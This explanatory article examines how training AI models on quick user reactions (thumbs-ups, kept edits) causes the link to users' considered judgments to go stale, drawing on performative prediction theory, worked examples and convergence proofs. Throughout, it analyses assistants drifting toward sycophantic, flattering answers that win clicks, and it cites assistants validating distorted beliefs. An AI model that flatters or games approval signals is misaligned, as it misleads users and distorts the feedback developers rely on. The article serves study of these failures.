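# How training an AI model on users' quick reactions changes what those reactions mean

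## Quick reactions, considered judgments and why the link between them goes stale

Developers of chatbots, coding assistants and recommender systems train their models partly on what users do just after seeing an output, such as clicking a thumbs-up, leaving a heart, keeping or undoing a suggested edit, continuing the conversation or closing the window. These reactions are *cheap signals*. They arrive within seconds or minutes, cost almost nothing to collect, and a popular product generates vast numbers of them. Developers would usually rather have the user's *considered judgment*, which is what that person would say about the output after time, information and reflection. These judgments are expensive and therefore scarce, because someone has to do the checking and reflecting.

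Developers estimate a rule, called the *proxy mapping*, for inferring considered judgments from quick reactions. They collect considered judgments on a small sample of outputs, work out how those judgments relate to clicks and other quick reactions to the same outputs, and use that relation to interpret the remaining reactions. The mapping can be a large statistical model or a product team's unexamined belief that a thumbs-up means a good answer. Training then adjusts the AI model's *policy*, its current way of choosing outputs, to raise the approval the mapping predicts.

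A proxy mapping, which predicts considered approval from clicks, can become outdated. It is estimated from the outputs of one version of the model and the clicking habits of that version's users at the time. Training changes the outputs, and the new outputs may change the users and their habits. If the developer keeps applying the old mapping to new clicks, predicted approval can rise steadily while the approval people would give on reflection stays flat or falls.

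Companies use different traces of user behavior. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a love, thumbs-up or thumbs-down emoji, or write explicit feedback. The paper gives a one-line rationale for using each signal as a proxy, such as that a thumbs-up indicates a "helpful or accurate response". The team found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators in training the models. However, those annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, which differs from a user's own considered judgment.

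Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, tracks whether the model's edits stay in the codebase and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company uses these responses to produce a new version of the model as often as every five hours. Programmers probably think more about keeping an edit than about sending an emoji, since they have to live with the code. But the feedback usually arrives within an hour, and many bugs take longer to surface. Time spent on a platform is an even weaker sign of what users value. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) points out that people presumably do not use Twitter to maximise their time on it; they want to share and read things that mean something to them.

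### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) makes the idea of a proxy mapping explicit. It calls a judgment fast if most people can make it easily in about thirty seconds or less, and slow if it may take deliberate reasoning, research or discussion with others. One example is a student looking for video lectures. A recommender system can count clicks and likes, but the student would rather have the verdict of another student who has tracked down the lecturer's sources. Clicks and careful verdicts agree when a lecture is inaudible or off-topic, but differ when it looks useful at first and turns out to be full of errors. If exposing those errors takes five hours of fact-checking, a million such verdicts would be too expensive to collect. The paper therefore proposes collecting a few slow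 judgments alongside many fast ones, and training an algorithm to predict the slow from the fast.

The researchers tried this on two tasks with volunteers recruited online. One task asked for quick estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Participants gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. The other task asked whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, with web searches allowed and periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. They then hid most of the slow judgments from the algorithms, to mimic a developer who can collect only a few. In the most severe version, they kept the slow judgment for about 3% of the question-and-person pairs.

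On the estimation task, one of the better methods, a regression that pools everyone's answers to a question, predicted slow judgments with a mean squared error of 0.098 when it had all the slow training data and 0.114 when it had 3% of it. Always guessing "50% likely" scored 0.138. On the political statements, the figures were 0.123, 0.127 and 0.137. The small set of slow judgments therefore gave a fair part of the improvement over guessing that the full set gave, but even the full improvement was small. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their data were poorly suited to testing these methods, because slow judgments were only somewhat better than fast ones and differences between people could hardly be separated from noise.

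The experiments also leave out the difficulty that a deployed model creates. The researchers drew their test cases at random from the same pool as the training cases, so the same people and questions could appear in both. No question changed in response to an algorithm, and nobody trained a system to produce questions that would score well with fast judges. The fast judgments were also early versions of the slow ones, since both estimated the probability of the same fact on the same scale. A thumbs-up need not be an early version of a considered judgment, and may instead express thanks, amusement or relief that the answer was short.

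Two ideas from economics describe what can go wrong once developers act on the mapping. The first is Goodhart's law, which says that optimizing for a proxy weakens its link to the thing it stands for. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The second is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. It says that a pattern in past data partly reflects how people had adapted to the government policy then in force, so the pattern may not hold once people adapt to a new policy.

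This can happen without anyone gaming the measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers follow its advice that they clog the road. They survey performative prediction, the field that studies such effects. Its central object is the *distribution map*, a function from each model to the data that appear once a developer deploys it.

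### Five causes of staleness

A proxy mapping can go out of date through *output shift*, in which the policy produces a different mix of outputs while people react to any given output as before. Suppose programmers accept short patches with little inspection but read long ones closely before keeping them. If training leads a coding assistant to write mostly short patches, programmers will keep more of its edits, and a kept edit will be weaker evidence of good code, even though programmers review patches the same way as before.

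In *reaction change*, people come to react differently to the same output because of what the model has shown them. A user may like praise at the top of an answer the first few times but find it irritating by the fortieth. Exposure can also make reactions more favourable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which discusses content recommendation, cites evidence that seeing a fake news story makes people think it is more accurate, and presumably makes them more interested in such stories later.

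*Audience change* is a change in which people use the system or which users react to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories appeal to readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. The remaining readers like the stories more, so a recommender system's measured performance goes up. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) describe how the data can contain fewer people from some group with each round of retraining until, in extreme cases, the group disappears from the data.

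Considered judgments can also change, and this is *standard change*. Someone who has read an assistant's breezy prose every day for a year may sincerely conclude, on reflection, that good prose is breezy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and two small clusters in the results show why the distinction matters. In roughly fifty instances, users had sent personal messages that the assistant drafted or coached, and many soon regretted it. In roughly fifty others, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs that the assistant had validated, and most continued to hold them. If a developer asked both groups for a considered judgment a week later, the users who regretted their messages would correct their first reaction, but those who still held the distorted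 beliefs would probably confirm theirs.

A transcript is weak evidence of what a person would have thought without the assistant, so these clusters suggest that users' standards changed but don't establish it. Such a change can be an improvement. For example, a user who learns statistics from an assistant will rightly judge its later answers more strictly. Fresh judgments reflect the new standard whether it is better or worse, so collecting more of them won't settle whether the developer should prefer it to the old one.

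Finally, *outside drift* is a change in the mapping that the model did not cause. During exam season, many of an assistant's users may be students who click thumbs-up on anything they can hand in. A news event or a rival product can have a similar effect.

Output shift, reaction change, audience change and standard change are all performative, meaning that training or deploying the model causes them. Outside drift has other causes. Because the distinction depends on cause, a performative change and outside drift can look identical in the data. For example, if the developer's records show fewer moderate readers, this is audience change if they left because the stories had become inflammatory, but outside drift if they left because a competitor had cut its price.

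Researchers who study drift often use a coarser division. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of cases changes but the relation between case and outcome holds, and concept shift occurs when that relation changes. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example of each. A triage system may change which patients come to a hospital without changing how their symptoms relate to their conditions, which is covariate shift. A warning that a patient will probably be readmitted may prompt care that prevents the readmission, so the same patient data then go with a different outcome, which is concept shift.

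Cheap signals complicate this division, because the same event can be covariate shift to someone who inspects the outputs and concept shift to someone who sees only the clicks. A small formula shows why. For each kind of answer k, let m(k) be its share of all answers, r(k) the rate at which people give it a thumbs-up, and e(k) the fraction of such answers that people would endorse on reflection. Suppose also that, within one kind of answer, a click carries no further information about endorsement. Then

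share of thumbs-ups that fall on endorsed answers = (Σ m(k) · r(k) · e(k)) / (Σ m(k) · r(k))

Output shift alters m, reaction change alters r, and standard change alters e. Audience change can alter r and e together, since both are averages over whoever is present, and outside drift can alter any of the three. A change in m, r or e changes the quantity on the left, which is the proxy mapping for a thumbs-up, unless the effects of several changes cancel out.

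### A worked example

Suppose that of every 1,000 answers an assistant gives, 800 are sound and 200 merely flatter the user. On reflection, users would endorse all the sound answers and none of the flattering ones. In the moment, they give a thumbs-up to 50% of the sound answers and 60% of the flattering ones.

The numbers are invented, but it is realistic to give flattery an edge. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic responses, ones that affirm what the user already believes, about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. Looking at clicks rather than quality ratings, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations they flagged as liable to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than usual.

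At the start, users give 400 thumbs-ups to sound answers and 120 to flattering ones. The thumbs-up rate is 52%, and 400 of the 520 thumbs-ups (77%) go to answers that people would endorse. A developer who checks this once would reasonably conclude that a thumbs-up is a decent sign of quality.

Training on thumbs-ups favours the kinds of answers that get more of them. If it shifts the mix to 500 sound answers and 500 flattering ones, and users' habits stay the same, users will give 250 thumbs-ups to sound answers and 300 to flattering ones. The thumbs-up rate rises to 55%, but the share that goes to endorsed answers drops to 45%. Using the old figure of 77%, the developer would estimate about 423 endorsed thumbs-ups per thousand answers, up from 400, when the true number is 250. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a somewhat similar real case, a GPT‑4o update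 that the company began to withdraw within days.

So far only the outputs have shifted, so the developer can correct the mapping without collecting new reactions or judgments, by reweighting the old judged answers to match the new mix. Each old sound answer counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each old flattering answer 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The 400 thumbs-ups on sound answers become 250, the 120 on flattering answers become 300, and the estimate comes out at the correct 45%. The developer doesn't need to label the answers by kind, because each answer's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This works only if the old sample includes every kind of answer the new policy produces. If the first version had never flattered anyone, there would be no reactions to flattery to reweight.

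Users' reactions can also change while the mix stays at 50/50. Users might tire of flattery, so that the thumbs-up rate on flattering answers falls from 60% to 30%. They would then give 250 thumbs-ups to sound answers and 150 to flattering ones, and the share of thumbs-ups going to endorsed answers would recover to 62.5%. Or they might come to expect flattery and find plain answers cold, so that the rate on sound answers falls from 50% to 30% while the rate on flattering answers stays at 60%. They would then give 150 thumbs-ups to sound answers and 300 to flattering ones, and the share would drop to 33%.

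| Situation | Sound / flattering answers | Thumbs-up rate, sound | Thumbs-up rate, flattering | Thumbs-up rate, all | Thumbs-ups on endorsed answers | Estimate from reweighted old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 / 20 | 50% | 60% | 52% | 77% | 77% |
| After training, same habits | 50 / 50 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| Users tire of flattery | 50 / 50 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 62.5% | 45% |
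| Users come to expect flattery | 50 / 50 | 30% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 45% |

Reweighting gives 45% whether users have tired of flattery or come to expect it. That is 17 points too low if they have tired of it and 12 points too high if they expect it. Reweighting relies on people still reacting to each kind of answer as they did when the developer collected the old data. Whatever weights are used, those data don't show how reactions have changed since.

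Performative drift can help as well as harm. When users tire of flattery, a thumbs-up becomes more informative than it was just after training. Sound answers now get a thumbs-up 50% of the time and flattering ones 30%, so further training on raw thumbs-ups would push the model back towards sound answers. A developer who tried to undo every change in user behaviour would work against this correction. When users instead come to expect flattery, its advantage grows from 10 percentage points to 30, and further training makes the problem worse.

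The overall thumbs-up rate will not show whether users have grown weary of flattery or come to expect it. It falls in both cases, from 55% to 40% with the weary users and from 55% to 45% with the others, so the healthier development looks worse on a chart. The size of the fall doesn't distinguish them either. If the weary users had still given a thumbs-up to 40% of flattering answers, the overall rate would have been 45%, the same as with users who expect flattery, but 56% of the thumbs-ups would have gone to endorsed answers instead of 33%. Separate rates for sound and flattering answers would reveal the difference, but sorting the answers requires the considered judgment the developer lacked in the first place. An automatic flattery detector would be another proxy, and it would eventually go stale too.

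People's standards can change without leaving a trace in the clicks. Take the model just after training and suppose that people come to endorse half of the flattering answers on reflection. The thumbs-up rate stays at 55%, but the share of thumbs-up that go to endorsed answers rises from 45% to 73%. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports a related result from tests of prediction models: a drift in the target can reduce accuracy while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The paper also found that drifts with different causes leave different patterns in the data. This is encouraging, but some of those patterns are in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and here the outcome is people's considered judgment, which developers seldom collect.

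Real records are just as ambiguous. In the feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a rise in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new models, which would suggest output shift. But the researchers note that the mix of people who give feedback may also have changed, or that users may have come to trust AI more, and they don't settle on a cause.

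Standard drift detectors would not have settled it. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that these tools detect changes in data but can't distinguish drift the model caused from drift that came from elsewhere. Their own method replaces the model's predictions for a set period with a fixed pattern that gives one label to some groups of cases and another to the rest, regardless of the truth, and then repeatedly swaps the labels. If cases multiply in whichever groups currently receive the label that would encourage them, the predictions are changing the data. In experiments on synthetic data, the method raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs. It detected less as more cases went to an ordinary model instead of the test pattern, so a developer has to disrupt the service to learn much. Even then, a positive result for a thumbs-up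 button would show only that the assistant is changing what people click. Somebody would have to ask users for considered judgments again to find out whether a click has come to mean more or less.

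## The mathematics of retraining on data the model has changed

A developer who suspects that clicks no longer mean what they did will usually collect newer clicks and retrain the model. The new model can change what clicks mean again, so the developer retrains again. The theory of this loop, called performative prediction, gives conditions under which retraining eventually stops changing the model and describes the model that results. Meeting those conditions does not by itself show that the resulting model is desirable.

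Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the theory, which they first circulated in 2020. Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z, such as the squared gap between a predicted reaction and the actual one. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data points come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the output of the distribution map for the model that the developer has deployed. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

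PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both the loss on each data point and the data points themselves. D(θ) can combine output shift, reaction change and audience change, and it includes standard change if the data include considered judgments. It excludes outside drift because deploying the same model at two different times must give the same distribution.

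A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. Retraining in this theory means finding the model with the lowest loss on the data from the last deployment, deploying it, and repeating.

### Retraining on a biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, which also works as an example of user feedback. Let X be +1 for an agreeable answer and −1 for a blunt one, and let the chance of a thumbs-up be

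1/2 + μX + εθX

The developer's model predicts 1/2 + θX, and the developer fits θ by minimising the squared error. μ is users' existing preference for agreeable answers. ε measures how strongly the model's predictions affect users' reactions, perhaps because the product displays answers with high predicted approval more prominently. The mix of agreeable and blunt answers stays fixed, so only the reactions to them change.

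With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, a model that starts at θ = 0 predicts a 50% thumbs-up rate for every answer. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of agreeable answers and 40% of blunt ones, so the best fit is θ = 0.1. Once the developer deploys that model, the rate on agreeable answers rises to 62.5%, and the next fit is 0.125. The fit after that is 0.131, and the fits converge to μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.133, where the model's predicted thumbs-up rate for agreeable answers, 63.3%, matches the rate users give.

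This stable model doesn't have the lowest performative risk. In the example, PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Predicted rate, agreeable answers | Actual rate, agreeable answers | Loss from chance in reactions | Loss from wrong predictions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 | 0 | 0.232 |
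| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.230 |

The optimal model overstates the thumbs-up rate on agreeable answers by five percentage points. It still has the lower total loss because deploying it makes users' reactions more lopsided, and lopsided reactions are easier to predict. A developer who deployed it and then retrained would immediately move away from it, to θ = 0.15.

### Why retraining converges

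Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

εβ/γ < 1

The *sensitivity* ε is a limit on how far the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and is the least work, in mass times distance, needed to turn one pile into the other. The *smoothness* β is a limit on how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. If the loss is pictured as a valley, tilting it slightly hardly moves the lowest point when γ is large and the sides are steep, but can move it a long way when γ is small and the valley is nearly flat.

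Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives a compact version of the argument that connects these quantities. The argument starts with two models whose parameters are a distance r apart. Each model is deployed and then retrained on the data it produced.

1. The two sets of data are at most εr apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. At any given point, the slopes of the two average losses therefore differ by at most βεr.
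3. At the best fit to the second set of data, the slope of the second loss is zero, so the slope of the first loss there is at most βεr.
4. The slope of the first loss grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its own lowest point. The two best fits are therefore at most εβr/γ apart.

Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and repeating it from any starting point leads to the same stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 with respect to reactions, so the factor is ε = 0.25. The distance to the stable model falls to a quarter of its previous value each round, from 0.133 to 0.033, 0.008 and 0.002.

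The guarantee fails if any one of these assumptions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which has no curvature, where retraining flips the parameter between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity. In another of their examples, the outcome is always 1 if the model predicts less than 1/2 and always 0 otherwise, so the data change abruptly at 1/2. No stable model exists in this case, and retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

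The linear case matters for systems that learn from clicks because expected thumbs-ups are linear in the probabilities a policy assigns to its possible answers. A developer who fully maximised them would therefore put all the probability on whichever kind of answer did best in the last round. If users tire of whatever they get most of, the policy would alternate between giving only flattering answers and only plain ones. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from a reference model, which provides some of the curvature that the linear objective lacks. Perdomo and colleagues recommend a similar quadratic penalty for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

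They also show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. The two are therefore close when the model's influence is weak and the curvature is strong. A developer can check for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. Checking for optimality is much harder, because the developer would need to know what data other models would have produced if deployed.

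### Learning a population and steering it

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Suppose the developer has deployed a model φ and is thinking of replacing it with θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they currently behave, and reducing it is *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from people behaving differently under the new model, and reducing it is *steering*. The equation is true by definition, so it holds for any model and any loss.

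In the coin example, the first round of retraining cuts the loss from 0.250 to 0.235. Learning accounts for 0.010 of this and steering for 0.005, so a developer who attributed the whole improvement to better knowledge of users would be wrong about a third of it. Replacing the stable model with the optimal one worsens the fit to current users by 0.0044, but steering reduces the loss by 0.0067, so the loss falls overall.

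Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for such gains, because each fit treats the latest data as fixed. But a developer can select for them by deploying several versions, waiting for users to adapt, and keeping the version with the best figures. Gains from steering users then count as much as gains from learning, so a team could end up steering its users without anyone having planned it.

Steering can be welcome, as in an example Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss: school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and they want that help to make the predictions wrong. But the loss in the coin example rewards only predictability. A model could reach zero loss if users approved of every agreeable answer and no blunt one, regardless of what they thought of those answers a week later.

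### A model can be stable on clicks and wrong about judgments

For a developer who cares about considered judgments, the main limitation of the theory is that stability concerns only the signal the model predicts. Suppose that, on reflection, people would endorse 80% of the blunt answers in the coin example and 50% of the agreeable ones. The stable model predicts thumbs-ups without error but still ranks the two kinds of answer in the wrong order. If the endorsement rates were swapped, retraining would produce the same sequence of 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, because the data do not record endorsement. The performatively optimal model has the same limitation and favours agreeable answers even more strongly.

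Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces contain no evidence against it. Their concern is that another model might predict the same outcome with a lower loss. The problem is more serious when the recorded outcome is a proxy, because even a model that predicts it perfectly can mislead. A developer who saw accurate predictions and parameters that had stopped changing could easily conclude that the system was working well.

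The theory can include considered judgments if the developer collects them. Let θ be the proxy mapping, and let each data point consist of an output, the reactions to it and a considered judgment of it. The loss is the mapping's error in predicting the judgment. D(θ) is the data that appear after the developer trains a policy to score well on θ and releases that policy. Retraining becomes *re-anchoring*, or re-estimating the proxy mapping with fresh considered judgments of the current policy's outputs. A stable mapping would still be correct after the training that relied on it. The mapping in the flattery example was not stable, because training on thumbs-ups made it wrong.

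That kind of stability is more useful but harder to achieve. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that new labels may require expensive human work, and that a bank may have to wait years to learn who defaults. A stable mapping is also guaranteed only to be accurate, and it can accurately predict that people would reject most of what the policy produces.

### Users with memory

Perdomo and colleagues assume that people's responses depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a *transition map*, which takes the deployed model and the previous distribution and returns the next distribution. This covers audiences who adapt gradually and groups who learn of a new model at different times, and so react to versions the developer has already replaced.

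Memory can stop retraining from converging when it otherwise would. In one example from Brown and colleagues, a model predicts a single number under squared loss. Without memory, the next outcome is 1 + εθ, where θ is the current prediction, and retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. With memory, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. Retraining has just set θ equal to d, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εd, and retraining converges only when ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.6, predictions without memory settle at 2.5, while predictions with memory that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. More generally, they prove that retraining with memory converges when ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β, with ε below 1, which is stricter than the condition for users without memory.

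Retraining can also appear to have converged when it hasn't, if users adapt slowly. Suppose that in the coin example only a tenth of the adjustment in users' habits happens in each round. Retraining from 0 then gives 0.1, 0.1025 and 0.1048. A developer who saw the parameter move by only 0.0025 in a round might think it had converged, although it would eventually reach 0.133. Halving the remaining distance takes about nine rounds, whereas each round removed three quarters of it when habits adjusted fully every round. At the fastest pace Cursor reports for Composer, nine rounds take less than two days. The calculation doesn't show how fast programmers' habits change, but a company can clearly retrain much faster than its users adapt.

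Brown and colleagues consider waiting for the audience to settle before each retraining. Their guarantee for this schedule requires more deployments than the one for retraining every round. But when several groups lag behind by different amounts, the two schedules need a similar number of deployments, and waiting requires fewer rounds of training. In their simulations of loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model, the model converged quickly when applicants could adjust only a little and cycled when they could adjust a lot. Later theoretical work such as *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) treats the version with memory as its general case.

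### Data that the model does not affect

A real change in clicks usually mixes the model's influence with outside drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data in round t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that the deployed model doesn't affect but that may change over time for other reasons, and α_t is the share of the data that comes from P_t. For an assistant, P_t might be the reactions of newcomers who have never used it, as long as the model didn't influence who joined.

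With this mixture, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/γ. The factor 1 − α_t is the share of the data that changes when the model does. If εβ/γ is 1.2, the original theorem does not guarantee convergence. If a quarter of the data is unaffected by the model, the bound falls to 0.9 and retraining converges, provided that the unaffected data does not change over time.

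If the part of the data that the model doesn't affect changes, the stable model changes too, and feedback enlarges the shift. Lee and Zrnic bound the shift in the stable model by the change in this unaffected part, α_tP_t, multiplied by a factor that grows with the model's influence. Their experiments used financial records of 30,000 people and simulated how those people would respond to a credit model. When the unaffected part was constant, retraining tracked the stable model best if that part was large. When it jumped at random each round, retraining did better if that part faded quickly. The formula separates performative drift from outside drift, but a developer's records contain only the mixture. Lee and Zrnic describe their assumptions about the loss and the distribution map as "still fairly restrictive".

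Including older data can also help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies retraining on a combination of the latest dataset and earlier ones. It shows that the 2020 result is tight, meaning that in some problems ordinary retraining converges no faster than a factor of εβ/γ per round. Under a related set of assumptions, averaging the last two datasets extends the guarantee, so that the quantity that had to be below 1 can be as high as about 1.155. In the original setting, however, no combination of old datasets can guarantee a factor better than half of εβ/γ. In a simulation in which rejected loan applicants change some of their details, using two datasets instead of one cut the change in loss after each deployment by nearly half, and adding more datasets brought progressively smaller improvements.

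A variant of the coin's updating rule shows where averaging helps. Suppose users react against whatever the model favours, so that ε is −1.1 and each new θ is 0.1 − 1.1 times the last. (A reaction this strong would eventually give impossible probabilities for a coin, but the arithmetic is the same.) The values swing ever more widely around 0.048, but the swings die out if each fit uses the average of the last two datasets. If ε is instead 1.1, the values move ever further in one direction, and averaging does not stop this under the same rule because both datasets shift the estimate in that direction. If outside drift has made an old dataset obsolete, including it adds error that persists through retraining until the developer drops that dataset.

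### Does retraining find quality in the end?

All these guarantees need the model's influence to be limited in some way. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can cope with influence of any strength, if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives prominence to videos with high predictions. Let s(X) be the part of watch time that owes nothing to the platform's predictions, let f(X) be the prediction, and let b be the strength of the feedback. Average watch time is then

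s(X) + b·f(X)

If the developer retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of c·f(X)² on large predictions, the next prediction is (s + b·f)/(1 + c). With repeated retraining, the predictions converge to s/(1 + c − b) whenever b is between −(1 + c) and 1 + c. The coin example is the case with s = μX, b = ε and no penalty.

With b = 3 and no penalty, predictions roughly triple every round. A stable model still exists, but it predicts −s/2, so it ranks the best videos last, and that low ranking makes its predictions come true. Retraining reaches this model only if it starts there. With a penalty of c = 6, retraining converges to s/4. These predictions are too small, but they rank the videos in the same order as s. Hardt's claim is therefore about direction, meaning the predictions' relative values and hence the ranking, and he says explicitly that their absolute values aren't preserved.

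Instead of penalising large predictions, the developer can rescale the predictions to a fixed size after every round. For positive feedback of any strength b, each round then multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and s by at most b/(a + b), where a is the strength of the unaffected part. If display ranking makes up 90% of a click and item quality 10%, as in Hardt's illustration, that factor is 0.9, and cutting the tangent to a tenth takes at most about 22 rounds.

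A developer can use the same equations to measure the feedback without retraining until θ stabilizes. In the coin example, the first two rounds change θ by 0.1 and then 0.025. The ratio of the second change to the first, 0.25, is the feedback strength ε, which the developer can use to calculate the stable value of 0.133. Hardt shows that this no longer works if the unaffected part or the feedback strength changes over time, so outside drift or users with memory would make the estimate wrong.

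What the result implies depends heavily on what s stands for. Hardt suggests the quality of a video, but s can be anything the model doesn't influence, including users' initial taste for flattery. In the coin example, s is the preference for agreeable answers that people had before the model arrived, and retraining recovers it faithfully. So the theorem gives a developer some reason to expect that the model's influence won't obscure users' original reactions during retraining, but no reason to expect considered approval unless the original reactions already reflected it.

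The ranking can also fail if feedback is stronger for some content than for other content. Hardt works out this case, where each item has its own b and a stable prediction of s/(1 − b). Suppose sound answers have s = 1 and b = 0.2, while flattering ones have s = 0.6 and b = 0.7 because they are more habit-forming. The stable predictions are then 1.25 for sound answers and 2.0 for flattering ones, which reverses the order. A penalty of c = 2 would restore the original order, giving 0.36 and 0.26, but the developer would have to know that a penalty was needed.

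Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of the training text in each round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the human distribution falls by a tenth every round. If the developer instead keeps all the old text in a growing pool and adds fresh and generated text in the same proportion, the distance falls only as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so the number of rounds must grow ten-billionfold to cut the distance to a tenth. Averaging over past rounds slows this loop because it approaches its target steadily from one side. Khorsandi and colleagues found a benefit in old data because their loop overshoots, and averaging damps the overshoot.

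In Hardt's model, a little fresh text is enough because the generated text only repeats the previous model. The same does not hold for a few considered judgments among many clicks, because clicks also reflect users' immediate tastes. If a developer pooled judgments and clicks as if they measured the same thing, the model would converge to a compromise between them, and with few judgments the compromise would lie close to the clicks.

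### Which assumptions fail for large language models

The convergence theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters, which isn't true of large neural networks. Khorsandi and colleagues use a version that requires strong convexity only in the model's predictions, and measures the model's influence on the data by how much its predictions change. This is more realistic, since users respond to a model's outputs, not to its parameters. But this version also assumes that the set of available prediction functions is convex and that training finds the best one, whereas developers of language models usually take a limited number of training steps from the previous version. Perdomo and colleagues also prove convergence for small steps, but they require a stricter limit on sensitivity and still assume strong convexity.

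The fourth step of the contraction argument, that a small change in the data moves the best fit only slightly, looks especially doubtful. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses how a language model's policy depends on its training reward, and argues that a flawed reward can tip the policy into a qualitatively different and more harmful style of behaviour. In a model trained on several kinds of task at once, removing a single dataset caused large and uneven changes in performance across the tests. If training can change a model this abruptly, the loop could fail to settle even when users respond smoothly.

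Sample size is another obstacle. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features in each data point. For twenty features, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples needed by about a million, and a conversation has far more than twenty features. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no usable assurance at this scale. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) addresses uncertainty from limited samples in such loops, including language models that train on data they helped to produce.

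The definitions of stability and optimality, and the split between learning and steering, don't depend on any of these assumptions. The counterexamples also hold, because they show that retraining can cycle or diverge even in very simple systems. It is reasonable to expect that weaker influence on users, a stronger penalty on change and a larger share of unaffected data will still make a loop more stable, but how stable any actual loop is remains unknown. When Kehrenberg and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2026, they knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and observing the data each one produced. The simulations in this literature start from real financial records or invented distributions, and the researchers choose the rule for how people respond.

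## Experiments with simulated judges and simulated users

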